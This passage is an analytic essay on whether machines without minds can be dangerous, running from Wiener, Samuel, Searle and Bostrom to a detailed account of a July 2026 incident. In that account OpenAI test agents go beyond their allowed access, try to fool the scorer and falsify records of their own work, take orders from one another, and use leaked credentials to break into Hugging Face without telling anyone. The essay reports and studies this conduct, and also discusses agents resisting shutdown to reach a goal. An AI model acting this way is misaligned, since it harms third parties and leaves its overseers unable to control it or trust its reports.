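Experiments of this kind can show that a model contains information and that the information affects what the model does, but not whether the model has any conscious experience. Gottlieb and colleagues explicitly assume that thinking can be entirely unconscious, and on that assumption a model could add, plan a rhyme and prove a theorem without experiencing anything. A functionalist would say that the right internal organisation is enough for consciousness, but functionalists can't apply this to a model until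 they agree on which organisation is the right one.

Asking a model whether it has experiences is no more help than asking whether it understands, since its training text is also full of people describing their experiences. Lindsey and colleagues could check a model's account of how it added two numbers against what had happened inside it, because they knew what addition involves and could recognise it there. Nobody knows what to look for inside a model to check a report of an experience.

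## Samuel against Wiener, Searle against Bostrom: danger without a will

Checking whether a machine really wants anything is about as hard as checking whether it has experiences. This would matter a great deal for safety if only things with wants of their own could be dangerous by themselves. Many people take step 3 to mean that a machine that doesn't think has no aims, so we need to worry only about human aims. In two well-known disputes, in 1960 and 2014, one side insisted that machines have no will, and the other answered that the danger didn't depend on their having one.

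The first dispute began when the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (*Science*, 1960) that learning machines could get ahead of the people in charge of them. Wiener had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. The paper's main example was an IBM program that played checkers. Arthur Samuel, who had written the program, replied in the same journal four months later.

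### How the checkers program learned

Checkers has too many possible continuations to work them all out, so Samuel's program looked only a few moves ahead. It listed its own legal moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those replies, and so on, then scored each position where it stopped. It assumed that the opponent would always choose the reply that was worst for the program, so it valued each move by the worst position the opponent could force. It then played the move with the highest value.

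The score came from a formula. Samuel picked out features of a position that matter to good players, and the program multiplied each feature by a weight and added up the results. A much simplified version might be:

score = 20 × (lead in pieces) + 4 × (lead in available moves) + 1 × (lead in men on the home row)

Men on the home row are useful because they stop the other side from getting kings. Suppose the program can play move A or move B, the opponent has two replies to each, and neither side is ahead in pieces.

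| Move and reply | Lead in available moves | Lead in home-row men | Score with weights 4 and 1 | Score with weights 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first reply | 4 | −1 | 15 | 5 |
| A, second reply | 3 | −2 | 10 | 0 |
| B, first reply | 1 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| B, second reply | 2 | 1 | 9 | 7 |

With weights of 4 and 1, the opponent can hold A to 10 points and B to 6, so the program plays A. With weights of 2 and 3, A is worth 0 and B is worth 7, so it plays B.

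Samuel's program could change its own weights. In one of his methods, it compared the formula's score for a position with the score it got by looking further ahead, which is usually more accurate. Suppose the formula gives a position 10 points, with 12 for three extra moves and −2 for being two men short on the home row, but looking ahead gives only 4. The formula's score was too high, so the program lowers the weight on available moves, which had pushed the score up, and raises the weight on home-row men, which had pulled it down. Samuel kept the value of a piece fixed, which kept the formula tied to something that wins games. After many small corrections, the weights might be 2 and 3, and the program would play B where it used to play A.

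Samuel chose the features, the value of a piece and the procedure for correcting the weights, but the new weights came out of the games, so nobody selected move B. According to American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence*, the program learned by playing various opponents, including itself, and began beating Samuel quite early on. Wiener reports that such programs became markedly better than their programmers after only 10 to 20 hours of play.

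*Arthur Samuel and the ‘Frontier of Automation’* (2021) quotes Samuel's 1962 general recipe for testing automatically how well the current weights perform and altering them to improve performance. Engineers still train neural networks this way, but no one chooses most of the features.

### Wiener's warning

Wiener wanted to reject "in its entirety" the popular view that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. Some of his contemporaries were already attracted to learning programs because they could produce more than that. According to *Irreducible worlds of inexhaustible meaning*, Oliver Selfridge argued in 1955 that such programs might make good decisions even if the programmer didn't adequately understand those decisions.

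Wiener accepted that people might in principle come to understand any machine they build, but he worried that they would understand it too late. A machine that works much faster than its operators may finish a task long before they understand how it was doing it. He compared the operators to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who may have healthy muscles but can't stand up because he can't feel what position he is in. Similarly, an operator may have a working off switch but not realize that it is time to use it.

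Wiener also worried about what people tell machines to do. If the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity, it may bankrupt him with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier. His other example was a learning machine that controls nuclear weapons, which would have to learn from war games because it couldn't learn from real nuclear wars. If the rules for winning those games differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win by those rules and sacrifice the country. Wiener concluded that when people can't intervene in time, they need to be sure that the machine's purpose is the one they want and not "merely a colorful imitation of it".

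The bottle factory can do all this without a will. It only has to keep making bottles, as the checkers program kept making the moves that scored highest on its formula. Wiener is less careful when he compares intelligent machines to clever Greek slaves, who must often have dominated their Roman masters. He says that complete intelligence and complete subservience don't go together. But the slaves had wishes of their own, which is why they didn't simply obey. A machine without wishes might still do exactly what its program specifies, however intelligent it was. That could also be disastrous, just as the factory ruins its owner by making bottles as programmed.

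Wiener also says that the checkers programs "most definitely escape" from the completely effective control of their makers. This is true only in a limited sense. Samuel couldn't predict his program's moves well enough to beat it, but he could end the game whenever he liked, and losing did him no harm. To show that this unpredictability is dangerous, Wiener needs his other two points, that the machine acts too fast for anyone to step in and that its purpose is slightly wrong.

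### "Nothing comes out which has not been put in"

Samuel called his reply to Wiener a refutation. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic", he wrote, as quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He added that a machine has no will and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of it that people haven't put in. Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* includes his phrase "Wiener to the contrary". Samuel argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are either ones the programmer specified in advance or "subsidiary intentions" that the machine derives from these by following the programmer's rules. In his view, anyone who disagrees must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

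This improves on Ada Lovelace's remark that a machine only does what we know how to order it to do, because Samuel allows for results that nobody ordered. Move B would be a subsidiary intention. Samuel wanted the program to win, he wrote rules for finding out what helps it win, and the rules led to B. He would probably have approved of B if asked during the game, so it isn't much of a stretch to call the intention his.

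Samuel's account is less convincing when the programmer would have hated the result. Suppose a shop owner tells the manager to cut costs, and the manager stops paying to maintain the fire alarm. The decision derives from the owner's aim, but the owner didn't intend to have a broken alarm and may be horrified to find out about it. We would normally say the manager made the decision. Samuel can't say the same of the machine, because he holds that it has no intentions of its own, so he has to attribute the decision to a programmer who never made it. It would be more accurate to say that nobody intended the result.

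So "put in by the programmer" is as ambiguous as Lovelace's remark. It could mean only that the result follows from what the programmer supplied and the record of play. That is true of move B and of the bankrupt bottle factory, but its being true doesn't prevent either. The phrase could also mean that the programmer had the result in mind, which was already false of a checkers program in the 1950s.

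Samuel also misses Wiener's point when he offers a choice between magic and mechanical people. Wiener mentions genies and other magical helpers because in stories they take their instructions literally. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and gets it as compensation after factory machinery kills his son. Wiener could agree that a machine isn't magical and has no will, and still say that it would carry out a badly worded order.

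In his reply, Samuel made an exception for the "neural nets" that some researchers were then proposing. He wrote that because nobody would know their internal connections, their behaviour would be unpredictable and so potentially dangerous. He didn't consider them a threat yet, because the largest nets anyone could build were closer in size to a flatworm's nervous system than to a human brain. But he thought practical ones, if they ever arrived, would need a much closer look than he or Wiener had been able to give them. Today's language models are neural networks, so by Samuel's own account his refutation doesn't settle the question for them. The idea that a programmer specifies a machine's intentions in advance has held up worse than any other part of the human-control side's case.

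Samuel and Wiener agreed more about who was to blame for the dangers of machines than about whether people could control them. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, still held that AI was "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In comments on one of Wiener's earlier papers, Samuel (1981) accused him of "an almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and complained that people who followed him were blaming the computer for human failings. But Wiener blamed people too. In the earlier paper, from 1952, he had written that the dangers of machines embodied "our own stupidities and shortcomings", and Samuel quoted this with approval. Asked in *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview for U.S. News & World Report, whether computers might get the upper hand, Wiener answered that they might, and that the danger was "essentially intellectual laziness".

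So Wiener could accept much of step 5 as a claim about fault, but he denied that people who are at fault must also be in control. A driver who falls asleep and crashes is to blame, even though he was not controlling the car.

### Searle's review of *Superintelligence*

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that a machine that far exceeded human ability in nearly every field could be very dangerous whatever its final goal was. A machine with the goal of calculating the digits of pi, for example, would in many situations have a reason to acquire unlimited resources and to remove anything that threatened to interrupt it, because both would help it calculate more digits.

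Searle reviewed the book that year in the *New York Review of Books* and found the prospect unreal. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*, a reply from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, quotes his argument at length. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Computers are not conscious.
2. Without consciousness, there are no real beliefs, desires or motives.
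3. So no computer can have a real motive to destroy us.
4. So computers rising up and killing us "all by themselves" is not a real danger.

Searle's example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Searle says that to play chess, Kasparov has to be conscious that he is playing and, for example, that a knight is threatening his queen. In Searle's view, Deep Blue was conscious of nothing, so it did not literally play chess, let alone want to win.

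Searle's argument rests on a distinction that Ned O'Gorman, a scholar of communication, explains in The Hedgehog Review (2014). A mountain exists whatever anyone thinks about it, whereas money exists only because people treat certain things as money. Searle puts a machine's computation in the same class as money. In his view, electrical changes in a chip count as calculating a chess move only because conscious people interpret them that way. He had used the bored man in the Chinese Room to make the same point about symbols.

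Searle accepts that computers can be dangerous, and finds it easy to imagine that a conscious person could program robots to kill every human in sight. He also agrees that behaviour is all that matters for many purposes, such as flying aeroplanes. But he thinks consciousness matters when people worry that machines will be malicious, because the malice would have to be real. The robot example is consistent with steps 4 and 5, since the robots would be killing for whoever had programmed them.

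### Why the replies are about behaviour

Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, answers that Searle has this backwards, because the danger of AI comes from what it does. A self-driving car can run someone over whether or not it is conscious, which is why Google had put so much effort into making its cars safe. Hibbard adds that malice is irrelevant to many of the dangers researchers worry about. For example, a machine that learns from human approval might find ways to change the people judging it instead of doing better work.

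MIRI makes the same objection and points out that Bostrom had anticipated Searle. Bostrom writes that his definition of superintelligence is "noncommittal" about conscious experience. In a footnote that names Searle, he says he thinks a machine could have true intentionality, but that this seems irrelevant to the book. MIRI's example of software causing harm without ill will is Knight Capital, an American trading firm. In 2012, faulty code in its trading software made millions of automatic decisions in forty-five minutes and cost the firm $440 million.

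MIRI also quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who gives a general reason to expect trouble. If a system optimises something that depends on only some of the things it can affect, it will often push the others to extreme values. Consider a delivery robot that chooses its route only by how long the trip takes. Suppose the trip takes 300 seconds if it brushes past the people outside a lecture hall, and two seconds longer for every metre of distance it keeps from them:

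time = 300 + 2 × (distance in metres)

The robot takes the least time when it leaves no gap between itself and the pedestrians, and its goal doesn't include them, so it brushes past. If the engineers require it to stay at least one metre away, it will stay exactly one metre away, even when a person would see that someone on crutches needs more room.

Baumeister defended step 3 by arguing that machines don't care whether they survive, because evolution never shaped them to. Bostrom's point about pi is the best answer. Suppose an AI agent ranks its plans only by how many lunches get delivered. It predicts that ten lunches will arrive if someone switches it off at noon, but forty if it first copies itself to a second computer. It will rank the plan with the copy higher. It doesn't need to fear being switched off or value its own existence, as long as staying on helps it deliver lunches.

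Russell says that any sufficiently capable system will prefer to keep itself going, but Deep Blue never did anything to stop IBM from turning it off, because it could choose only among chess moves. To resist being switched off, the lunch agent needs access to a second computer and the ability to predict what a shutdown would do to the deliveries. So how dangerous goal-directed behaviour is depends on what the system can do, how far ahead it can plan, and what its goal leaves out. All of these are easier to investigate than whether the system is conscious.

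Searle's best answer would be to insist on the words "all by themselves". Knight Capital had an accident, and nobody would call it an uprising of trading software. If a far more powerful system ruined a country in a similar way, he could fairly call that an accident too and say that someone had built something badly. But he was reviewing a book about whether such accidents could happen. Calling them accidents gives no reason to think that they can't, and a machine with no real motive could still kill people.

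Searle might instead suppose that a machine without consciousness would never plan well enough to be a threat. MIRI admits that this can't be ruled out, since nobody knows what consciousness does for people. But Searle can't easily use this argument, because he assumes in the Chinese Room that a system without understanding can give perfect answers. He would have to explain why good planning needs understanding when perfect Chinese doesn't.

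His review therefore uses "aims" in two ways. If an aim is a conscious motive, step 3 may well be true of every existing computer, but then a machine can be dangerous without aims. If an aim is just an outcome that a system keeps steering towards, lacking aims would make a machine much less dangerous, but step 3 is false even of Deep Blue. Progress in AI since 2014 has not weakened Searle's claim about conscious motives, since nothing a machine does could refute it.

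O'Gorman thinks Searle is right about computers but doesn't find the review very reassuring. He thinks the greater danger is already here, because people often behave as though computers have beliefs and desires. He also questions Searle's demand that a truly artificial intelligence duplicate what a brain does, as an artificial heart duplicates pumping. An artificial heart doesn't skip a beat when its owner is terrified, so it duplicates only the part of the heart's work that its users need. One could say the same about a planning program, which may lack everything that makes human planning conscious and still duplicate the part that gets things done.

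### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett, who thought the Chinese Room misleading, spent much of his career on the question of when something has beliefs and desires. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he describes three ways to predict what a thing, such as a chess computer, will do. From the physical stance, one works out its next move from the state of its circuits and the laws of physics, which is hopeless in practice. From the design stance, one assumes it will work as its designers intended, as most people do with an alarm clock. From the intentional stance, one treats it as a rational agent. One works out its aim and what it ought to believe given what it can detect, then predicts that it will do whatever best serves that aim.

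Anyone who plays against a good chess program ends up taking the intentional stance. The player thinks, "If I leave my rook there, the program will take it," and is usually right without needing to know anything about the program.

Dennett goes further and claims that to have beliefs and desires is just to behave in a wide range of ways that the intentional stance reliably predicts. A thermostat can have at most a few very crude ones, since it has little behaviour to predict and the design stance predicts it just as well. Searle objects that Dennett's account describes only what people find it useful to say, and that the program behaves merely *as if* it wanted the rook. Block's lookup table is a problem for Dennett too, because one could predict its replies by treating it as a sensible person, even though it only looks up stored sentences.

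The two philosophers disagree about whether the program really wants the rook, but both would expect to lose it. People worried about dangerous machines can therefore use the intentional stance before anyone settles whether machines have minds. MIRI similarly argues that we can predict what bears are likely to do without knowing whether they are conscious.

The stance can also mislead. Wiener noticed that the checkers programs beat their programmers but were clumsy at finishing off an opponent, because they used the same strategy throughout the game and it stopped working well when few pieces were left. An opponent who assumed that the program was simply trying to win would not have expected this weakness and would have given up too early. The same mistake is possible with a language model, which may plan skilfully in one situation and fail in a slightly different one that looks easier to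 us.

### Agency without intelligence

The philosopher Luciano Floridi, whose book *The 4th Revolution* Searle criticised in the same review, has since defended a position that combines parts of both sides. In *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (2023), he argues that engineers have found out how to get things done successfully without intelligence, rather than creating a new kind of it. A dishwasher, for example, doesn't need to wash plates as an intelligent person would, because people have built a box in which hot water and a timer are enough. Floridi thinks much of AI succeeds in a similar way, partly because people adapt their surroundings to suit the machines.

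Floridi's idea of agency is deliberately modest. In a 2004 article, he and J. W. Sanders proposed that an agent interacts with its surroundings, can change its own state without outside prompting, and can change the rules by which it does so. On a generous reading, Samuel's program would meet these conditions. It responded to an opponent's moves, worked out its own, and adjusted the weights it used to choose them. Floridi and Sanders argued that such an agent could be a source of good or evil without being morally responsible for it.

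Searle would presumably reply that this isn't agency, and in ordinary English he may be right. But Floridi's view is useful even to someone who prefers another word, because it separates claims that the five-step argument conflates. Floridi accepts something like the no-thought claim but rejects the inference that a machine which doesn't think can't act. He can still hold people responsible for what the machine does, but he needs a reason other than its passivity, such as that people chose to build and release it.

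### Whether machines will ever be able enough

Hibbard's reply works only if machines can become capable enough to behave dangerously on a large scale. The roboticist Rodney Brooks doubted that they could in a 2014 blog post, "Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat". He thought people were mistaking real progress on particular problems for progress on the far harder task of building an intelligence with feelings and a will. He pointed out that people had flown winged aircraft for over a century before anyone got one to land on a branch like a bird. That took long mathematical work on how a wing stalls, as well as more computing power. If we are "spectacularly lucky", he wrote, AI might have the intentionality of a lizard within thirty years, and robots that use it will be useful tools.

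Brooks was right that faster computers don't automatically produce new abilities, and MIRI agreed. His confidence about timing was harder to justify. He cited a study of 95 predictions to show that nobody knows when human-level AI will arrive, then told everyone to relax. Kaj Sotala, who co-wrote the study, objected that if nobody knows, it might come soon.

Later progress casts doubt on this part of Brooks's view. Eleven years after his post, language models produced proofs at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in July 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face. Neither result shows that machines have a will, and they may still have less intentionality than a lizard. But if so, their lack of intentionality is a poor guide to what they can do and how dangerous they can be.

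Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, make a separate argument that doesn't depend on consciousness. They say engineers would need a mathematical model of the mind to build a machine that does what a human mind does. But the brain is a complex system, they argue, and nobody can make a complete mathematical model of a complex system. Biologists can't even model a single-celled organism, in which more than 100,000 biomolecules interact. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that general intelligence in a machine is mathematically impossible, not just beyond present technology. They also say that machines will have no will of their own, but their main argument doesn't depend on this.

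This is a better defence against Bostrom than Searle's, because it is about what machines can do. If it is correct, a machine will never plan well enough across the whole range of human affairs to take them over, whether or not its motives are real.

The argument is weakest in assuming that matching an ability requires a complete model of whatever already has it. Samuel had no model of his own brain when he wrote a program that beat him at checkers. Landgrebe and Smith can answer that checkers is a closed game with fixed rules, whereas life keeps producing situations that no model or training data covers. One of their examples is how long to pause in a conversation, which depends on whether the setting is a cocktail party or a memorial dinner, who the other person is, and whether they have just glanced at their phone.

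The book came out in 2022, a few months before ChatGPT. If its argument implies that machines can't hold an ordinary conversation, there is already evidence against it, because judges have failed to tell language models from people in typed chats. But those chats lasted only five minutes and didn't test conversation in settings such as a cocktail party. The mathematical claim has not been refuted, since nobody has produced a complete model of a brain or of a conversation. But engineers may not need one, because training gave language models abilities that nobody had first described in equations.

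One can also accept everything Landgrebe and Smith say about general intelligence and still reject the claim in their title. Machines without general intelligence may still end up running things if people hand decisions over to them and then lose the skill to take those decisions back. In 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* was sailing from Bermuda to Boston when its satellite navigation lost contact with its antenna. The system kept reporting positions, but they were wrong, and the crew trusted them for more than thirty hours as the ship drifted off course. At one point an officer failed to report that he hadn't seen an important buoy, because the instruments gave him no reason to worry. The ship ran aground on a sandbank. Wiener had imagined operators who couldn't tell in time what a fast machine was doing, but the officers of the *Royal Majesty* had more than a day to notice the error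 and could still steer the ship.

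## The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

From May 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's research systems were leaving one another messages and reaching the internet in ways that nobody had authorised. In July, about 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, although no person had told them to. OpenAI had had about two months to notice that something was wrong, compared with more than a day for the officers of the *Royal Majesty*.

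Most of what is known comes from two reports published on 26 August 2026. One is OpenAI's own technical report. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is a study of about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and wrote. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep such systems under control.

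### What OpenAI asked the agents to do

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and use security flaws in software. Each agent got a target program with one specified flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. The agents were told that any other approach would fail. To measure the models' full capabilities, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally stop them from doing dangerous cyber work. It ran the agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, without direct internet access, and intended each agent to work alone.

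Many of the tasks were probably impossible, because the specified flaw gave no way of reaching the flag. The test's developers hadn't intended this, but they estimate that it affects 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks. OpenAI found 198 tasks, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved. These made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another.

OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on 7 July. By the next evening, one agent had concluded that its task was impossible. It discovered that it could leave notes for other agents on a shared service for installing software, and it asked for help there. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted on this improvised message board, and by 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack that followed ran on a research model that OpenAI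 never planned to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use, though with filters.

The agents soon worked out how to produce the flag without solving the task, and they could have submitted it for full marks. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym, and they wrote in their working notes that the scorer would also check how they had got the flag. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, but hundreds of agents spent days trying to defeat one, for example by replacing the target program with an easier one or by falsifying the records of their own work. One agent coordinated much of this and sent hundreds of assignments to the others.

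The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that someone had left exposed online and shared them on the board. Over the next three days, agents used these credentials and previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software to take over parts of its systems. According to OpenAI, they ran commands on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories and some other private data. Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, and more than 90 per cent of them joined in.

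In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that the models had been trying to get the test solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the main motive was instead to find out how the scorer worked, since many agents were already confident that their tasks had no solution. They had an AI model classify 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified about 60 as mainly trying to understand the scorer and roughly 30 as mainly trying to find solutions or other agents' records. The two motives overlap, and Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check the classifications in detail.

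The same analysis found that 66 of the 100 agents showed a broader interest in getting credentials and shared infrastructure, often without a clear idea of how these would help. This is what we would expect from Bostrom's argument about the machine that calculates pi, because more access is useful for almost any goal.

### Who found out

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, cut off the agents' access on 13 July and announced on 16 July that an AI agent had compromised its systems. On 17 July OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's own data.

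By then, agents were also taking over parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to investigate, and the next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI learned that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so while dealing with the break-in. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

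OpenAI stopped the test, and by 25 July it had halted all work with the research model and the models derived from it. It also paused one kind of training on its latest models intended for release. On 26 August its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of what agents running on its more capable models write while they work. The most serious alerts go to staff at any hour, who are supposed to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

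### Who caused it, ordered it or could have prevented it

People plainly caused the break-in, in the sense that they set up the conditions for it. OpenAI built the agents, switched off the filters and gave many of the agents tasks they couldn't do. It had also trained them in ways that encouraged cheating. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent broke into the place where the original was stored and copied it, and the training program rewarded the result. As with Turing's reward signal, this made cheating more likely in future. OpenAI found that agents probed their surroundings for such shortcuts more and more often during one of the training runs that produced the research model.

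By Porter and colleagues' test, the causes include OpenAI, whoever left the credentials exposed, and whoever wrote the flawed software at Hugging Face.

It is much harder to find anyone who ordered the attack, since the instructions allowed the agents to exploit only the specified flaw in the target program. The agents' aim of fooling the scorer might count as one of Samuel's subsidiary intentions, because it came from training, supplied by people, that rewarded high scores. But it contradicted what people had told the agents to do and defeated the purpose of the test, because a score obtained by cheating is little evidence of whether a model can exploit the specified flaw. So the strong version of step 4, that a harmful machine is carrying out human aims, is false here. The weaker version, that the harm happened while people were using the machine for their own purposes, is true.

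The agents received orders from one another. In OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one agent notes that it shouldn't do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and pauses. Another agent then posts "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first treats this as authorisation and carries on, although no person had given the second agent any authority to pass on. Wijk and colleagues report one researcher's possible explanation, that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases.

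OpenAI could have prevented the break-in, and it had several warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some and failed to act on others. OpenAI's technical report gives the dates:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents in an ExploitGym run. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it.
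- On 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the shared service and it went down. Staff found that someone or something had gained administrator access to it. They rebuilt it, which happened to wipe the message board, and restarted the tests on 7 July.

The leaders who handled the July outage didn't realise that the agents had been communicating or why it mattered. OpenAI says the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that alerted one. One of them wrote, in the researchers' paraphrase, that reporting exposed credentials wasn't its task.

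Wiener's point about speed fits the attack but not the weeks before it. During the attack, the agents went from one compromised server to controlling several groups of servers in under 13 hours. Porter and colleagues also require foresight, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have predicted an attack by hundreds of agents. But in May, agents in training had used exposed credentials to get into Hugging Face accounts, apparently without any link to the July attack. OpenAI therefore had records of something quite similar, whether or not anyone had read them.

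OpenAI has accepted some blame. *The road ahead* says that "this incident should never have occurred" and that some early signals should have led to an earlier response. The technical report, published the same day, says only that those signals "could have" done so. Neither document names a person who was at fault, and *The road ahead* describes the agents' actions as ones "that no human directed". A company can accept blame even if none of its employees deserves much of it, which is one form of the responsibility gap that people fear from autonomous weapons. Whether anyone must compensate Hugging Face is a separate question of liability law.

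### A badly contained tool, or conduct that nobody intended

On one reading, the break-in was an industrial accident in which OpenAI ran a powerful system without its safeguards in a poorly secured environment. This reading explains well when the trouble occurred. Agents were more likely to join the message board if OpenAI had let them work for longer, and could also be more likely to join when their task was harder. When OpenAI later ran the test with the instructions and software it uses in its public products, the tendency to break into other systems could fall more than a hundredfold. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account of the attack, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He thought it was finding out what it could do and being fairly cautious.

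The other reading treats the break-in as conduct with a pattern. A faulty lock explains how the agents got out, but not what they did next. Many shared their discoveries when this brought them no benefit. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, so that the others could learn something. One agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access. Another vetoed this because it would amount to manipulating a person, and the first agent obeyed, although both were using a system that agents had broken into. A few refused to take part in the attack, and one wrote that it was "clearly unethical".

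A defender of the human-control claim can say that training produced this pattern too. OpenAI had trained its models to persist and to collaborate, and they did both in situations where it didn't want them to. That is probably right, so the two readings are closer than they first appear. Neither implies that any person intended the attack, but they differ over what would happen next time. If poor containment was the main problem, better sandboxes and solvable tasks should fix it. If the models had acquired a general tendency to get round obstacles and recruit one another, the same behavior should appear elsewhere, including in places nobody has thought to secure.

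Experiments could help decide between them. Researchers could give the same model solvable tasks, or an easy way to report a broken task, and see whether it still breaks out. METR has called for independent investigations of such incidents. According to The Decoder, METR wants the investigations to establish, among other things, whether particular training runs produced the behaviour, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and whether the developer's remedies deal with the causes. Wijk and colleagues couldn't answer these questions because their agreement with OpenAI didn't cover them. They also couldn't run experiments on the research model, which OpenAI had locked away even from its own researchers.

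The evidence so far is mixed. The hundredfold drop favours the first reading, but it comes from OpenAI's own preliminary tests, and it is less reassuring with tens of thousands of agents running. Roughly, the same drop in July would have left about seven attackers instead of 700, but a single agent started the message board and a single agent found the credentials. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found keys that the earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access to the shared service. Wijk and colleagues add that agents from other companies have reportedly set up improvised message boards too. So the tendency doesn't seem to be limited to one model, although weak containment may have contributed in those cases as well.

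### Whether the agents were thinking

The agents' working notes can read as if the agents had minds. One agent wrote "OH MY GOD!" when it found the message board, and others described their help to their peers as altruistic. Wijk and colleagues say the agents knew the attack was outside their task. One agent wrote "We should continue" because the task was impossible and its peers were attacking.

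This is good evidence of thinking in some senses of the word. The agents solved hard technical problems and tried another route when one failed, so their behaviour was goal-directed. If that is all it means to have an aim, step 3 is false of them. But the notes don't show that the agents understood what they wrote or felt anything while writing it, since they could have learned to sound excited from their training text, which is full of excited people. The notes may also be wrong about how the agents reached their decisions. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, described adding two numbers by a method it hadn't used. Searle could accept every fact in both reports and still say that no agent had a real motive.

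The investigators had to decide how far to trust such a system without settling that question. They had six days at OpenAI's offices, too little time to read all the records, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of them, although agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack. They noticed that the model tended to take the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and it once failed to make clear that an agent had been deceptive. They found no case in which it had lied to them, but they warn that they might have missed one.

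## Pope Leo XIV's encyclical: machines as instruments of human power

On 25 May 2026, Pope Leo XIV published *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical, or formal letter of Catholic teaching, on artificial intelligence. It has five chapters and 245 numbered points, according to LaPresse (2026). Leo had signed it on 15 May, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on the condition of industrial workers. Like Samuel and Searle, *Magnifica Humanitas* claims both that machines have no minds and that people are behind what machines do.

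### What Leo writes

Leo writes that AI systems do not understand what they produce and have no conscience. He also writes that technology takes on the character of the people who devise, finance, regulate and use it, and he asks for responsibility to be defined at every stage.

*Antiqua et Nova*, an earlier Vatican document on AI, gives background to Leo's denial that machines understand. According to Catholic Outlook's *Magnifica Humanitas*, it treated intelligence in its fullest sense as an openness to truth that involves conscience, responsibility and a soul. On this definition, no computer without a soul could be intelligent, however well it performed, so test results can't count against this view or against Searle's. Someone who doesn't believe in souls will want another reason to deny that machines understand. But Leo's practical conclusions require much weaker assumptions. To hold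 a robot's maker responsible, one only has to deny that the robot itself can be responsible, and Porter and colleagues deny that without mentioning souls.

The remark about character goes further than the usual comparison with neutral tools. A kitchen knife is the same whoever buys it, but a video app that a company trained to keep teenagers watching is still designed to serve the company's aim in a home where the parents mean well. Leo also usefully includes the people who finance and regulate technology. Samuel and Baumeister wrote mainly about programmers, who may have less influence on a product than an investor who wants it released by the spring.

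These people often want different things, though. A delivery robot's engineers may want it to be safe, its investors may want it to be fast, and the city may want it off the road. The result could be a robot that speeds along a crowded pavement, which none of them would have chosen. It would partly reflect all of their aims without carrying out any one of them.

Leo's request that people define responsibility would make little sense if responsibility always traced back to someone automatically. The request supports step 5 more as a goal for companies and lawmakers than as a description of how things are.

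### Systems that people grow

Leo also describes AI systems as more "cultivated" than "built" and says that their makers understand them poorly. That is a fair description of training, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that technology takes on its makers' character. A gardener chooses the seed and the soil but does not decide the plant's exact shape. Similarly, OpenAI wanted to measure how well its agents could exploit software flaws, but hundreds of them tried to fool the scorer.

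One way to reconcile the two ideas is to say that makers can pass on their character without meaning to, as parents pass on habits they would rather hide. A company rushing for high scores may reward shortcuts and so train its models to look for them. This is plausible, but having a bad habit does not make a model an instrument of anyone's power.

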